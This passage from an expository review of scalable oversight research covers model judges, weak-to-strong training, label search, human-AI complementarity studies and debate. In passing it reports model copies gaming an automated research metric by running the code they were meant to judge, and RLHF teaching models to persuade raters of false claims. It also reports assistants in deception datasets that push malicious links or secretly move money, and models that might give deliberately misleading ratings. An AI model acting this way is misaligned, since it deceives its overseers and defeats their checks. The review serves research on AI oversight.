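*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even simpler method, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it. In the simplest case, if training fits this reward exactly, each round squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% would give them 69% and 31% after one round, and 84% and 16% after two. As with majority votes, the more probable answer gains whether or not it is correct.

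Laboratories have since used model judges more widely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread from preference labels to evaluation, and then to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader model applies to an answer. The criteria for the transit question might include whether the answer estimates running costs for both designs and whether it identifies who would lose a bus route. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the result. DeepSeek's grader for mathematical proofs is similar, although experts scored the first proofs it trained on.

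Leading laboratories still used human labels in 2025. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe an Anthropic experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet that treated "production-grade" human labels as the standard to match. They also suggest extending Constitutional AI by having a model decide which answers follow each principle while people check that it interprets the principle as intended. That check is difficult on tasks that people cannot judge well, so researchers have looked for methods that need less from the supervisor.

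### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the model's prior to override mistaken labels, whereas Constitutional AI relies on it to interpret a principle. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of a human supervisor and a large one in place of a future model that knows more than people do. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, then trained the large model only on the small model's labels for new examples, which included some errors. If the large model already understood the task, these labels might be enough to show it which task was wanted, and it could do better than its supervisor.

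It usually did. The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR).

| Task | Training on the weak labels alone | With an additional technique |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, up from about 25%, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
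| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors; over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed labels up in stages |
| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

The technique for language tasks rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weak labels. This amounted to training it on a mixture of the weak labels and its own answers. Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% probability that a statement is true, and the strong model leans towards false, which counts as 0. If both count equally, the target becomes (0.70 + 0) / 2, or 35%, so the strong model learns to answer false. The technique helps when the strong model's own answer is right. When the two models were close in size, it sometimes made the results worse.

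Plain weak-to-strong training did worst on preferences between answers, the task closest to the one RLHF depends on. The most useful addition for this task was to train the strong model first on the text of the conversations, without the ratings. Burns and colleagues suggest that this made the task more salient, meaning easier for the model to pick out from everything else it had learned.

The main danger is that the strong model will learn to imitate its weak supervisor. With unlimited data, training on the weak labels alone would eventually reproduce the supervisor, including its mistakes, for a PGR of 0. In the experiments, the strong models did copy some mistakes, but larger ones copied fewer. This result may be too encouraging. Before the experiments, the strong models had not been trained to predict a smaller model's mistakes, whereas models trained on human writing have had a lot of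 practice at predicting human mistakes. The strong models had also been trained on human discussions of many of the test subjects, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods, using a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion. On a set of preferences between chat answers, two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but that the second-best made coding results worse.

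The copies could submit unlimited attempts and see the PGR of each one, which requires ground truth to calculate. A developer supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such score to guide the search. Some copies also avoided using the weak model at all, for example by running the code they were supposed to judge, and the researchers disqualified those attempts.

One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how much can depend on the prior. It estimates how often the weak model is right on examples of a given kind and combines this with the strong model's own leaning. Suppose the weak model chooses A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives B an 80% chance:

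odds of A = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.58, or a probability of 37%

The method therefore changes the label to B. If the strong model gave B only a 52% chance, A would still have a probability of 68% and the weak label would stand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method on Anthropic's own preference data with Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise, because the strong model's probabilities were too close to 50% to correct many labels. They had asked it to choose between A and B immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first might produce stronger preferences.

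### Labels that agree with each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues did away with the supervisor altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts from examples without labels and searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × (sum of log-probabilities) − number of contradictions

For each example, the log-probability measures how likely that example's label is under the model, given all the other examples and their labels. The number α sets how much these log-probabilities count compared with contradictions.

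One illustration uses four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. Labelling the claims false, true, false and true satisfies this rule and fits a single idea of harmlessness. If each label had a 90% probability given the other three, the log-probabilities would add up to −0.42. Labelling honesty as more harmless than lying, but cheating as more harmless than writing correct code, would also satisfy the rule, but the labels would predict each other less well. If each had a 50% probability given the other three, the sum would be −2.77.

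The rule against contradictions is meant to exclude trivial solutions, such as labelling every example "true", which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. When the researchers removed the rule, they almost always got a trivial solution on one task, but rarely on another.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. The search keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start. The probability of keeping a change that lowers the score depends on the size of the fall and shrinks as the search goes on. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

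The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | Labels from the search | Labels from people or an answer key | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 (answer key) | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (answer key) | 81.9 |
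| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one rater per pair) | 65.2 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 (answer key) | 77.0 |

The blog task matters because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels could not have brought a model to 80%. The model had learned the relevant patterns in pretraining, and the search found them without anyone pointing them out.

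In the experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and then used that model to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. But the scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the result doesn't establish that people would have liked the two assistants equally.

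A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), offers an explanation for results like these. Labels that a pretrained model can predict from each other have a short description given what the model learned in pretraining (its prior). Favouring such labels works like a penalty on complicated rules, which helps a model avoid fitting accidental patterns in its training data. How strong the argument is depends on how close the prior is to the truth on the task.

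### When the model finds the wrong concept

The search can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. The correct choice in each pair was the poem containing the word "sun", but they asked the model only which poem was better. Llama 70B did no better than chance. Its labels may still have agreed with each other, since it applied its own standard for a good poem.

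A one-sentence written principle would solve this particular problem, but instructions do not always determine which concept a method finds. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When prompted for a statement's political leaning, the methods mostly predicted leaning. When prompted for whether the statement was true, all but one group of methods still gave predictions that matched political leaning better than truth.

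A similar experiment used mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct solution and an incorrect one, and in some prompts a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than two. The researchers think the drop depends on how salient the distraction is, and a character's agreement is apparently very salient to a language model.

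Unlabelled data can also be lopsided. If a developer wants to find malicious computer commands, nearly all the available examples will be safe. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at ranking malicious commands above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another method trained on labelled comparisons of which number was larger, instead of on commands. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model.

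The methods were also about as confident on contested political claims, which had no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Some of these tests are artificial, and Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the original label search. They instead fed the model's earlier guesses back into its prompt, which takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Their most serious warning is that developers need all such methods most where no correct answers exist, so a method that has learned political leaning instead of truth could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

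### Judging research proposals

Model judges also have trouble where experts have an opinion but cannot easily reduce it to rules. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

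Reliable human labels were hard to obtain. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, and four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. At first, a researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about whether a technique would work. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence.

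Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs, which took about 90 hours of researchers' work, based on the times they report for each stage.

The 77% figure comes from a simulation. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had rated it without discussing it with the labeller. They then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. The two scores often came from different people, one of whom might have been stricter, so 77% probably understates how often a single researcher would agree with the label. On the 50 pairs where one researcher other than the labeller had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

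With so few pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points. Only Fable 5 was clearly above chance, though narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, but most of the other models did not improve consistently.

Some of the errors were systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If both of its figures come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, far fewer than guessing would get. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

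The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. But agreement is the relevant standard for a laboratory that wants a model to stand in for these researchers, and the models fell well short of it.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Using a model's labels instead of human ones often means exchanging random errors for systematic ones. Human raters make many random errors because they get tired, misread things and differ in their standards. A model applies much the same standard to every pair, so any flaw in that standard can affect all of its labels.

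Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors. If each rater picks the better answer 65% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five raters would be right 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 would be right 94% of the time. But a model that always gets the same 20% of pairs wrong will be right 80% of the time, however often a developer asks it.

The difference between random and systematic errors matters even more once a reward model trains on the labels. Suppose raters prefer accurate answers to flattering ones but pick the wrong one 30% of the time by accident. A reward model fitted to their choices still scores the accurate answer 0.85 points higher. If a model judge instead picks the flattering answer 90% of the time, the reward model scores that answer 2.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning will produce more flattery. *Reinforcement Learning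 from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a biased stand-in for human ones. It describes work that combines many AI labels with a few good human ones, which can reveal how far off the model's judgement is.

In one experiment, however, Wen, Ankner and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from their search. Models given the search's labels as examples did substantially better than models given the randomly damaged ones. The likely reason is that the search's errors made sense to the model, while random errors obscured the task. Random errors also have little chance to average out because a prompt has room for only a limited number of examples, 160 in one of the tasks. The experiment measured accuracy on a fixed test and did not examine what happens when another model trains for a long time to exploit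 the remaining errors.

Human errors are not always random either. In the earlier experiments on misleading answers, RLHF taught models to persuade raters of false claims, and the human labels used to train Anthropic's older assistants consistently favoured refusals. Adding more raters does not correct a bias they all share, but using a model with a different bias might be an improvement. A developer can only find out whether it is by checking some of the labels against a source more reliable than both the raters and the model.

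Accuracy is not always the only consideration. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might ask people for labels. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, if they represent the wider population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their choice.

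A model can fairly easily replace human labellers whose job is to extend a developer's judgement, because the developer can inspect and overrule its labels. When labels are used as evidence, a model's labels are only as reliable as the model is on that question, and a thousand labels from one model are not a thousand independent opinions. But a model doesn't represent anyone, so it could at most predict what a representative group would decide. Coyne recommends separating the judgements within a task and treating each one accordingly. In the transit example, a developer might let a model check the arithmetic in a cost estimate, ask engineers about the risk of flooding, and let residents decide how much longer some of them should walk so that others can have a faster train.

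## Does help from a model make human evaluators more accurate?

A developer can give human raters a model as an assistant. The model can point out errors, find evidence or do part of the work, but the rater still decides which answer is better. A rater with this help should be more accurate than either the rater or the model alone. If the model alone were just as accurate, the developer could use its verdicts and do without the rater. Experiments have often shown that help from a model improves people's judgement, but much less often that people with help outperform the model alone.

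### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, the scheme that Leike and colleagues proposed, uses this kind of help repeatedly:

1. A person judges a model's work on a task simple enough to judge alone, and these judgements train the model, A₁, as in RLHF.
2. The person judges a harder task with help from A₁, and these judgements train a second model, A₂.
3. A₂ helps the person judge a still harder task, and the process continues.

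In the transit example, the person might first train one model to compare cost estimates with the accounts of similar projects, and another to list the neighbourhoods that a design leaves without a stop. The person can check both models' work using the accounts and a map. With help from these two models, the person might then judge whole designs well enough to train a third model to produce them.

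The person judges only the finished design and does not need to know which of its hundreds of decisions made it good or bad. The model learns that through reinforcement learning. For the scheme to work, the helpers' work has to be easier to judge than the design itself, and the reward model has to learn what the person wants accurately enough. Leike and colleagues proposed the scheme as a research direction, without guaranteeing that it would succeed.

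### Critiques and invented faults

Four years later, OpenAI tested a single step of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about short texts and to critique the answers. In one example, a story praises a quiet king who does all the work himself, and a model describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. A useful critique is that the answer should mention the video game setting. A labeller can confirm this quickly, because the story calls the king "Minecraft Steve".

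Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than labellers who worked alone. Labellers with help also found 50% more of the faults that people had deliberately planted in misleading answers. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault.

Most of the faults that assisted labellers reported came from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as unassisted labellers found faults, which suggests that they found only about half as many faults themselves as unassisted labellers did. In this experiment, the same model wrote the answers and the critiques, so this reliance would be a problem if the model overlooked the same things in both roles.

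The critics also failed to explain some of the flaws they could detect. Saunders and colleagues measured how well each model could tell flawed answers from good ones, and compared this with how well it could explain the flaws. They found no clear evidence that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models. A critic that can recognise a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it gives a labeller little help.

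Critics can also invent faults. The models in this experiment had to write a critique even when an answer was perfect, so the researchers trained them to estimate separately whether each critique was valid. CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that looked for bugs in code, faced a trade-off between thoroughness and accuracy. If a program has two bugs, a cautious critic might report only one, while a thorough critic might report both along with three that do not exist. The programmer would then have to investigate all five reports and may believe some of the false ones.

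In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They suggest that a person and CriticGPT together might still be harder to fool, because a model that learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses would also have to fool the person.

### Questioning a chat assistant

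Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiments were more encouraging. Participants who could question a chat assistant freely answered more accurately than either unaided people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the assistant and asking it for specific facts helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found another possible explanation. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

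This simple strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, while the model is right 65% of the time on both kinds:

person alone = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%

person who defers when unsure = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%

The person scores ten points higher than the model without questioning any of its answers. This gain would disappear if the model already knew everything the person knew. The explanation does not cover Bowman and colleagues' other task, questions about long stories, where participants also outperformed the model.

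Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right but not always. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. On average, participants would have done slightly better by accepting all of the model's answers than they did by judging them.

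One possible reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A person who expects the model to be right may read its explanation less critically. To counter this, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than the others, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

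More time and internet access did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

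### Combining ratings by confidence

A developer can also combine human and AI judgements without showing either to the other. Human–AI complementarity means that the combination is more accurate than people or the model alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes and the developer has some way to choose between them:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + errors corrected − errors introduced

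The second term is the share of items where a correct human rating replaces a wrong AI rating, and the third is the share where the reverse happens.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It repeated this 50 times, then used the most common verdict as its rating and the share of valid attempts that agreed as its confidence. People rated the 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or lower.

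| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but almost 11 points more accurate on the 280 sentences. These were about 15% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

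Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy with that of an unaided group. Only search results with selected quotations made a significant difference, raising the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well helped them a lot when the verdict was right, and they agreed with it about 85% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than they would have alone. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. Quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had rated correctly, and did no measurable harm on the others.

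A quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI rejects a sentence saying that a bridge opened in 1932 because it found a quotation saying that builders finished the bridge in 1931. A rater who sees only the quotation may notice that a bridge can open some time after it is finished, but also showing the rater the AI's verdict gives them a reason not to think it through.

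The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of raters. In that round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them significantly less accurate. Practice may also account for part of the 91.3% in the table, because many of those raters had taken part before.

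### Nine datasets and a stronger rater

The fact-checking experiment had two advantages. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect on 1,886 items from nine datasets. The items included graduate-level science questions, web research, puzzles, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

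Over 420 people answered the questions without help from the researchers' model, although they could search the web. That model was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. It answered 98% of the questions in one dataset correctly, so the researchers excluded that dataset. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the rules for combining answers and tested them on the other 952.

GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%. The combination's gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone is about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

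People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. If the developer could identify all of these, accuracy would rise to almost 78%. The model's confidence did not identify them, even after the researchers had adjusted it to match average accuracy. A model that is right on 70 questions out of 100 and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has accurate confidence on average, but a developer cannot use those scores to find the 30 mistakes. Similarly, on the deception tasks, Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures of confidence, and none separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

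On other tasks, the questions that were hard for the AI were often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues examined the items in each dataset on which the model was least confident. Of the 122 such items in the test set, the AI got 46 right and a majority vote of people got 43. Passing the uncertain items to people had brought a large improvement in the fact-checking experiment, but it could help little here, so the researchers' fitted rules kept the AI's answer on 93 to 99% of all test items.

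The researchers also tested two kinds of help on these uncertain items. In the simpler one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. By majority vote, participants with help got 47 items right, one more than the AI.

Almost all of the clear improvement came on items the AI had answered correctly, where individuals gained 17.4 points. On items it got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants still adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time on those items, which Xu and colleagues describe as over-reliance. This was milder than the over-reliance in the fact-checking experiment, since people were no less accurate than without help.

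### Subtask delegation

In the other kind of help, GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks, answered each one, and stated its confidence. Participants had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the replies into a final answer. The table shows how many of the 122 uncertain items each method got right.

| Dataset | Items | People alone | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
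|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Puzzles and reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception, three datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation helped with web research because many of the questions consist of separate look-ups. To find a politician who joined a council in the same year as another event, for example, a participant can look up the year, then the council's members. The two correct answers to very hard questions also came from narrow searches, one of them about a note in a Scarlatti sonata.

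People contributed little to the improvement on long stories. The model passed them only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the AI alone did equally well. On graduate science, delegation failed because most questions required several expert considerations at once. For some questions, the model answered every subtask confidently but wrongly, so no participant had to check anything.

All 17 deception items went wrong because the model wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation and none about whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini's ten subtasks covered matters such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, but the 14 subtasks covered spreadsheet columns and payment checks. A person reading the whole conversation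 could have asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the subtasks directed attention elsewhere.

Apart from the puzzles, the results for each dataset come from 4 to 20 items, so the three improvements total only eight items. The participants were not experts in science or law, and Xu and colleagues tested only one way of dividing tasks. A better model might divide them more sensibly, but it would also leave fewer errors for people to correct.

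### More safety tasks and newer models

In October 2026, a follow-up by Shi, Christ and colleagues, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested more capable models on tasks closer to real oversight. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive messages, dangerous instructions to household robots and questions about bias. They compared these judgements with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

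Unaided people scored 62.5% by majority vote and Sonnet scored 65.3%. The gap was small partly because the researchers had excluded tasks that were easy for a model. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing, which sends each item to whichever of the two would get it right, would have reached 78%. Pairing Sonnet with Gemini would have helped less, because the two models tended to fail on the same items. Perfect routing between them would have reached only about 75% on the test items, compared with 78 to 79% for either model paired with people.

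Shi and colleagues changed both kinds of help to address the earlier problems. In the version with suggested answers, raters saw up to three from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence in them. In the version with subtasks, Gemini wrote out the overall question and an explanation of why each subtask mattered to it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with subtasks, but raters' mistakes became more like the model's.

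| | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this loss. On detailed instructions that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

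When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list rarely chose the right one. On one deception dataset, they did so only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random. When questions were split into subtasks, people mostly reviewed answers that Gemini had already filled in. Gemini supplied 96% of the subtask answers for questions about different cultures.

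The comparison has some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues could not confirm that raters were randomly assigned to receive help, and each kind of help came from a different model. The assistants could not search the web, although the models did so when answering some questions alone. This may be why suggested answers lowered people's accuracy on web research by 26 points.

Routing did no better than before. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. They also instructed a model to route items using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as people being better at spotting social manipulation. On average, its choices were no better than using the AI for everything.

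### What people still contribute

A person can be less accurate than a model and still catch mistakes the model misses. In the robot tasks with detailed instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused. On reports about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had wrongly called deceptive and made the opposite mistake on only two.

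A system that consults people only when the model is uncertain misses many of these errors. In 39 cases on the unsafe robot tasks, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers agreed, so the router kept a wrong answer that people would have corrected. Having people judge a random sample of the confident answers would correct only the errors in that sample.

The timing of assistance may matter as much as its content. If raters commit to a judgement before they see the model's answer, the developer has an independent opinion to compare with that answer. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, as well as assistance that shows evidence without a verdict. Both approaches take more of the rater's time than approving an answer, and extra time did not reliably improve accuracy in their experiment.

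People also contribute judgements about what they want. Jain and colleagues argue that people by definition know best about human preferences, and that even a model that predicts these preferences well cannot be sure of them in completely new situations, such as a kind of transit service that no city has tried. This argument applies to people's own preferences, and is not a reason to prefer a rater's guess over a model's about a fact or about somebody else's wishes.

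Another reason to keep people involved is that a capable model might deliberately give misleading ratings. Its stated confidence would then be useless for deciding which cases to send to people, and a second copy of the model might share its aims. Jain and colleagues point out that people can be dishonest too, but that institutions have long experience of guarding against this. Human judgement protects against misleading ratings only if it stays independent of the model, and most of the assistance in these experiments made it less independent.

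Developers who switch entirely to AI raters still need people to train and test those raters. Jain and colleagues expect experts to find it increasingly hard to give reliable answers for these tests. Without such answers, a developer could not tell whether a new form of assistance was correcting the model's mistakes or persuading people to agree with them.

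## Does having models argue protect a weak judge?

If a model might be misleading a judge, a developer can add a second model and reward it for exposing the first model's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so neither model benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

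### One line of argument

In one example, somebody asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The argument continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

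All the points and counterpoints about a holiday would form a tree too large for anyone to read. The debaters choose one path through it. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so the path is evidence about the branches the judge doesn't see. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

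The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which it leaves to be tested by experiment. Where this holds, honesty is the best strategy. No debater has to defend a falsehood, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. After training, the developer can use the first answer without the argument.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below 1,000, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether one number at a time is prime. The correct answer is 168, but Alice says 170. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and she says 95 below 500 and 75 above. The second count should be 73, so Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half again. She can't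 give correct counts for both parts because they have to add up to a wrong total. After about ten divisions, a single number remains, and the judge checks it. A range of 10³⁰ numbers would need only about 100 divisions.

A judge who can check an answer can settle more questions than one who has to find it, and each further round of argument extends the range. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computation, and the researchers treat it as an analogy.

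The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and could change its claim during the debate.

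### How debate differs from amplification

Like debate, amplification can in theory solve any problem in PSPACE, because it can divide a question repeatedly. But each copy of the model answers only its own subquestion and has no stake in the other replies. In a debate, Alice is responsible for her whole argument and her reward depends on the final verdict, so she has a reason to defend an early mistake instead of admitting it.

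Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of models at every step, so that no model would gain anything by defending what an earlier one had said. The judge would then have to decide which statements in the middle of an argument were good, which may be much harder than picking a winner. Similarly, an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves lost it.

Debate has an advantage when good subquestions are hard to think of. In amplification, a person or a model imitating one has to think of them, whereas in debate Bob is rewarded for finding the weak point in Alice's argument. Debate can also be shorter. If Alice recommends one of a thousand destinations, Bob can beat her by naming a better one. Amplification would have to compare destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on for about ten levels.

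### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

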